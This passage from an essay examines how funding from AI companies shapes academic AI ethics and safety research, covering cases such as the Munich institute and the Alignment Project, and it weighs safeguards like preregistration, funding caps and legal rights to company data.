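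Data on how people use AI products is even harder to get. Developers hold records of conversations, complaints and failures, so outsiders have to work from press reports and small collections of leaked or donated chats. Strauss and colleagues add that partnerships with universities usually give restricted access and require the company's approval before publication. If so, depending on companies for data leads directly to the publication problem Oostrom found in medicine. A centre could study a chatbot's effect on lonely teenagers for two years and then need the company's permission to publish the results.

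Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities cannot compete with companies at the frontier and should concentrate on judging the quality of research and acting as a counterweight to private interests. Ethics and safety centres already try to do something close to this. But judging a system requires more access to it than an ordinary customer has, and universities lack that access.

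### Munich, Google's council and the safety funds

In 2019 the Technical University of Munich accepted $7.5 million from Facebook to found an AI ethics institute. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who had helped write the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI, told a meeting of university leaders that companies were cultivating ethical debate to delay regulation. He said the university had badly damaged its reputation. Christoph Lütge, the institute's head, replied in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) that the institute had "no obligation" towards Facebook, and that the outcome mattered more than the motive.

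Lütge's reply covers the terms of the gift but not its renewal, and an institute that owes a donor nothing may still hope for another $7.5 million. Metzinger's charge is also hard to test, because the institute could delay regulation even if every paper it published were honest and critical. Testing the charge would require evidence on whether legislators postponed a rule because the institute existed, and neither man offered any. The EU adopted its AI Act five years later, so any delay was not indefinite.

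After employees and the public objected to its work with the US military, Google announced an external advisory council on AI, then disbanded it in a scandal over one of the proposed members. Abdalla and Abdalla treat the council as public relations. It had even less independence than the Munich institute, because Google could disband it at any time, whereas Facebook could not have closed the institute simply by announcing it. There is no sign that the council changed any Google product before it ended.

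More recent money has gone mostly into AI safety. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million, the same sum that Facebook had given Munich, to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute set up in July 2025 for research on keeping AI systems under human control. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says one reason is that some approaches are best pursued outside the leading laboratories. The fund had reached £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI, when the AI Security Institute announced the first 60 grants. Its other backers included Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian and Australian governments' institutes and several philanthropic donors.

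A separate charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers OpenAI's grant, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026). A government institute, the charity and a dozen or so other backers therefore separate the company from researchers who win money from the fund. This should protect their findings better than a direct gift would, but it does less to protect their choice of questions, because the fund supports only research on alignment, which developers need in order to sell reliable products.

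Company fellowships give researchers less distance from their funder. OpenAI launched one for outside safety researchers in 2026, and Anthropic runs a similar programme that provides funding, mentors and computing power (Campus Technology, *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research*, 2026). Fellows usually publish their work, but a fellow whose salary, supervisor and computers all come from one developer is open to all three mechanisms. This arrangement may also be the quickest way to get an idea into a product, since the mentor works for the company that would have to adopt it.

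### The case for company money

Some evidence suggests that company money helps researchers. Aitken and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Gulbrandsen and Smeby in which academics with industry funding published more than others. They also note that such funding can let people examine newer and more interesting topics. Companies probably choose academics who are already productive, as Stanford's centres did, so the money may not have caused all of the difference. Funded academics could also publish more while avoiding certain subjects.

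The argument from access is stronger. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical work on AI is nearly impossible unless companies open up systems they protect as trade secrets, so academics who want to do good must expose themselves to conflicts of interest. Magnus Rattray of the University of Manchester, who was involved with the Alan Turing Institute, made a similar point about data to Times Higher Education. He found it hard to imagine a national AI institute that did not work with business, although he would have preferred companies to pay tax and governments to fund the centres.

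Other funders have agendas too. Ministers pushed the Turing Institute towards defence, and many of the academics Berman and colleagues interviewed worked under public funders and universities that rewarded partnerships with companies. Replacing company grants with government ones would not remove company influence if the government grants required a company partner.

Philanthropists also influence what researchers study. Open Philanthropy's large grants for work on risks from advanced AI probably drew researchers to that subject. Strauss and colleagues partly blame the neglect of everyday harms on a philosophy of existential risk, which they say spread through company research and eventually reached universities through centres at Berkeley and Stanford. They do not test this against other explanations. A researcher interviewed by Bo and colleagues complained that at a conference meant for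 both communities "the safety groups have money and presence". The line between company and charitable funding is not always clear. Abdalla and Abdalla repeat a report that Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, took advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund.

A foundation, however, usually has no product in the study. It can decide which questions researchers ask, but it seldom gains or loses money from the answer, so the medical evidence on skewed findings applies to it much less. A centre funded by several foundations may also find one that will pay for a subject another avoids. One foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, helped fund both the critical study by Strauss and colleagues and a safety fund that the leading developers created.

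Google itself has argued that funding sways research. In 2017 it dismissed a report on its payments to academics because the campaign group that wrote it received money from Oracle, a rival. If that objection is fair, it also applies to research by academics Google funds.

Research groups that refuse company money can still depend on the companies, as METR does for free access to their models. A non-profit manager in Bo's study funded fellowships for university students because universities offered ethical oversight and neutrality. That works as long as the students can do their research without a developer's help.

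### Which safeguards work

Disclosure is the most common safeguard but, by itself, one of the weakest. Most medical trials declare their sponsors, but the bias persists. Wilson's team disclosed its funding, but Pymetrics still advertised an independent audit. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* provides a more direct test because only some of the trials had made their full protocol available. Of the industry-sponsored trials with an available protocol, 90% favoured the sponsor, compared with 84% of those without. The difference could be due to chance, but it does not suggest that openness reduced the bias.

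Disclosure may still help readers. Oostrom cites some evidence that doctors discount trials with industry funding. Disclosure also helps researchers who study the problem. Abdalla and Abdalla could not establish the funding of 44% of the professors on their list. FAccT asked for more detailed declarations from 2022. Students often do not know who funds the laboratories they work in, and Young and colleagues want a common funding registry for all of computing that covers laboratories and departments as well as individuals.

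The best evidence is for registering a study before it starts. Leading medical journals began to require this in 2005, and Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was significantly smaller afterwards. It was also smaller for registered trials than for unregistered ones. Other rules and attitudes changed during the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but it addresses the cause she identified, which was that unwelcome results went unpublished. An AI centre could do the same with a paid audit by announcing in advance the product, the test, the pass mark and the date for publishing the result. If Wilson's team and Pymetrics had done so, Young and colleagues would not have had to guess whether a failing grade would have been published.

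A contractual right to publish is a weaker version of the same idea. In 2018, Facebook promised that it would have no control over what a group of independent academics published about social media and elections. Such a right stops a company from blocking a paper, but a researcher can still quietly drop one because she wants the next grant. A duty to publish would cover both cases, with a short delay if the findings include a security flaw.

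Pooled funds work only if the backers want different things. The tobacco industry's research council was a pooled fund with eminent scientific advisers, but it failed because all its backers sold cigarettes. The Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded in 2016, brought companies together with campaign groups and academics. Access Now, one of the campaign groups, left in 2020 because it saw no evidence that the partnership had changed its corporate members' attitudes. The Alignment Project is better placed because its backers include governments and charities as well as developers.

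Evidence from medicine weakly supports mixing funders. Among the most-cited industry-sponsored trials, 92% of those funded only by industry favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of those that also had other funders. But 80% is still high, and the difference may arise because outside funders choose to join the trials whose outcomes are least certain.

The protection an outside administrator provides can also end because the administrator closes. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a fund with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several charities. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, administered it at first. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the forum, which is the developers' own industry body, took over managing the fund. Nothing suggests that the grants got worse, but anyone relying on an outside administrator should put in writing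 beforehand who would replace it.

Researchers have not tested caps on company funding in AI. Young and colleagues cite medical reviews in which favourable results became more common as industry's share of the funding rose, which suggests that a lower share would help. Even with a cap on the total, a centre may still be vulnerable to the loss of company money. Abdalla and Abdalla doubt that the Vector Institute in Toronto, which gets about a third of its money from industry, can ignore that risk. If a centre has a budget of £3 million, losing a single donor of £1 million would mean redundancies, while losing one of five donors of £200,000 each would cut its budget by 7%. A limit per company therefore matters as much as an overall limit, at least when the companies do not all object to the same finding. Caps also depend on a steady public grant. The Engineering Research Centers came under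 pressure to do shorter-term work once their public grants ended.

Rattray told Times Higher Education that the Turing Institute ringfenced industry money for particular projects to keep it out of others. This protects the other projects but not the ringfenced ones, where the company's interest is strongest. Abdalla and Abdalla would go further and separate AI ethics from computer science departments, so that companies could keep funding technical work while ethicists took none of their money. That separation would also make it harder for ethicists to influence engineers.

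None of these measures deals with researchers' dependence on company data. Strauss and colleagues propose a legal right of access in three tiers. Approved academics would see limited samples of usage records, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. In return, companies would get some protection from lawsuits, much as American banks do when they report suspicious transactions. No one has tried this for AI on the scale they describe, and a company might keep poorer records if it knew that outsiders would read them. But researchers with a legal right to the data could finish their studies without having to stay on good terms with the company.
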